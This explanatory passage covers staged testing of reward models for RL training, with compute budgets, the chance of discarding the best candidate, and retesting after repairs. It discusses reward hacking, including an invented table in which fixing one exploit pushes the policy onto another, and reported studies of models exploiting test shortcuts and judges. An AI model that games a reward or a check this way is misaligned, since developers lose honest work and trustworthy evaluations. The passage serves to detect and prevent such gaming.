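A staged design saves computation by using cheap tests to remove bad candidates before any long run. Suppose a developer has 20 reward models:

1. Score all 20 on a benchmark and on pairs with planted flaws, and keep the ten without a severe failure.
2. Let each of the ten select from a shared pool of sampled answers, check the selected answers with the reference measure, and submit empty and truncated answers. Keep five.
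3. Train a small policy on each of the five with three seeds, at 12 GPU-hours per run. This takes 180 GPU-hours. Keep two.
4. Run the full protocol on the last two with three seeds each and three shared controls, which takes 13,824 GPU-hours.

The training runs take about 14,000 GPU-hours in total, compared with 96,768 for the full protocol on all 20. The first two stages add little compute.

Testing in stages saves work but can discard the best reward model. If each of the three early stages has a 90% chance of keeping it, it has only a 73% chance of reaching the last stage. Early stages should therefore reject reward models for clear failures, not small differences in score. Dou and colleagues built two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, that were similarly good at predicting human preferences. When they were used to train Llama-3.1-8B with PPO, the policy trained on the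 larger one averaged 56.3 on the benchmarks and the other 52.7. With Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was only 0.6 points, so even a trial run could have made the two reward models look interchangeable if it had used only that policy.

A candidate reward model that passes the low-compute tests still has to go through the last stage, because training a policy against it may expose errors that those tests did not cover.

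### Testing again after a repair

A failed test produces examples of overrated answers, which developers can use to retrain the reward model or to add a rule against the exploit. The repaired version is a new reward model, so the old results no longer apply. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that patching a reward can cause an abrupt shift to a different, more sophisticated failure.

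In an invented example of how this can happen, the reward model scores honest answers at 0.80, exploit A at 1.00 and exploit B at 0.95. Each exploit makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's answers. The table uses the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with β = 0.02.

| Answer | Share with the original reward | Share after a repair that lowers A to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 89% | 0% |
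| Exploit B | 7% | 64% |
| Honest | 4% | 36% |

Reviewers of the original run would have seen mostly exploit A. The repair removes it completely, and exploit B takes its place.

Developers should train fresh policies on the repaired reward rather than continue training the old ones. A policy that has collapsed onto one exploit may rarely write an honest answer, so it might fail to recover even if the repaired reward is sound. It may also have lost the variety needed to find another exploit.

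Checking that the known exploit no longer works is a useful first step, but it can't replace a new training run. When Thaman closed off shortcuts in the test environments, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. But these finished models had not trained in the repaired environments, so they had no chance to learn new exploits there. Li and colleagues trained new policies against a repaired judge, and none learned to exploit it in ten runs. By the calculation for clean runs, a failure rate of up to 26% per run remains plausible.

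The next test must not reuse examples from the repair, and it should use new prompts and seeds. If reference scores served as labels for the repair, the retest also needs a different reference measure, because the reward model may have learned the old measure's mistakes.

Repeated rounds of repair and testing also make it more likely that a flawed reward model will pass by luck. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of passing each test by luck, and none of the repairs fixes the flaw. After five rounds, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. A developer who stops at the first pass should report how many rounds came before it and confirm the result with additional seeds.
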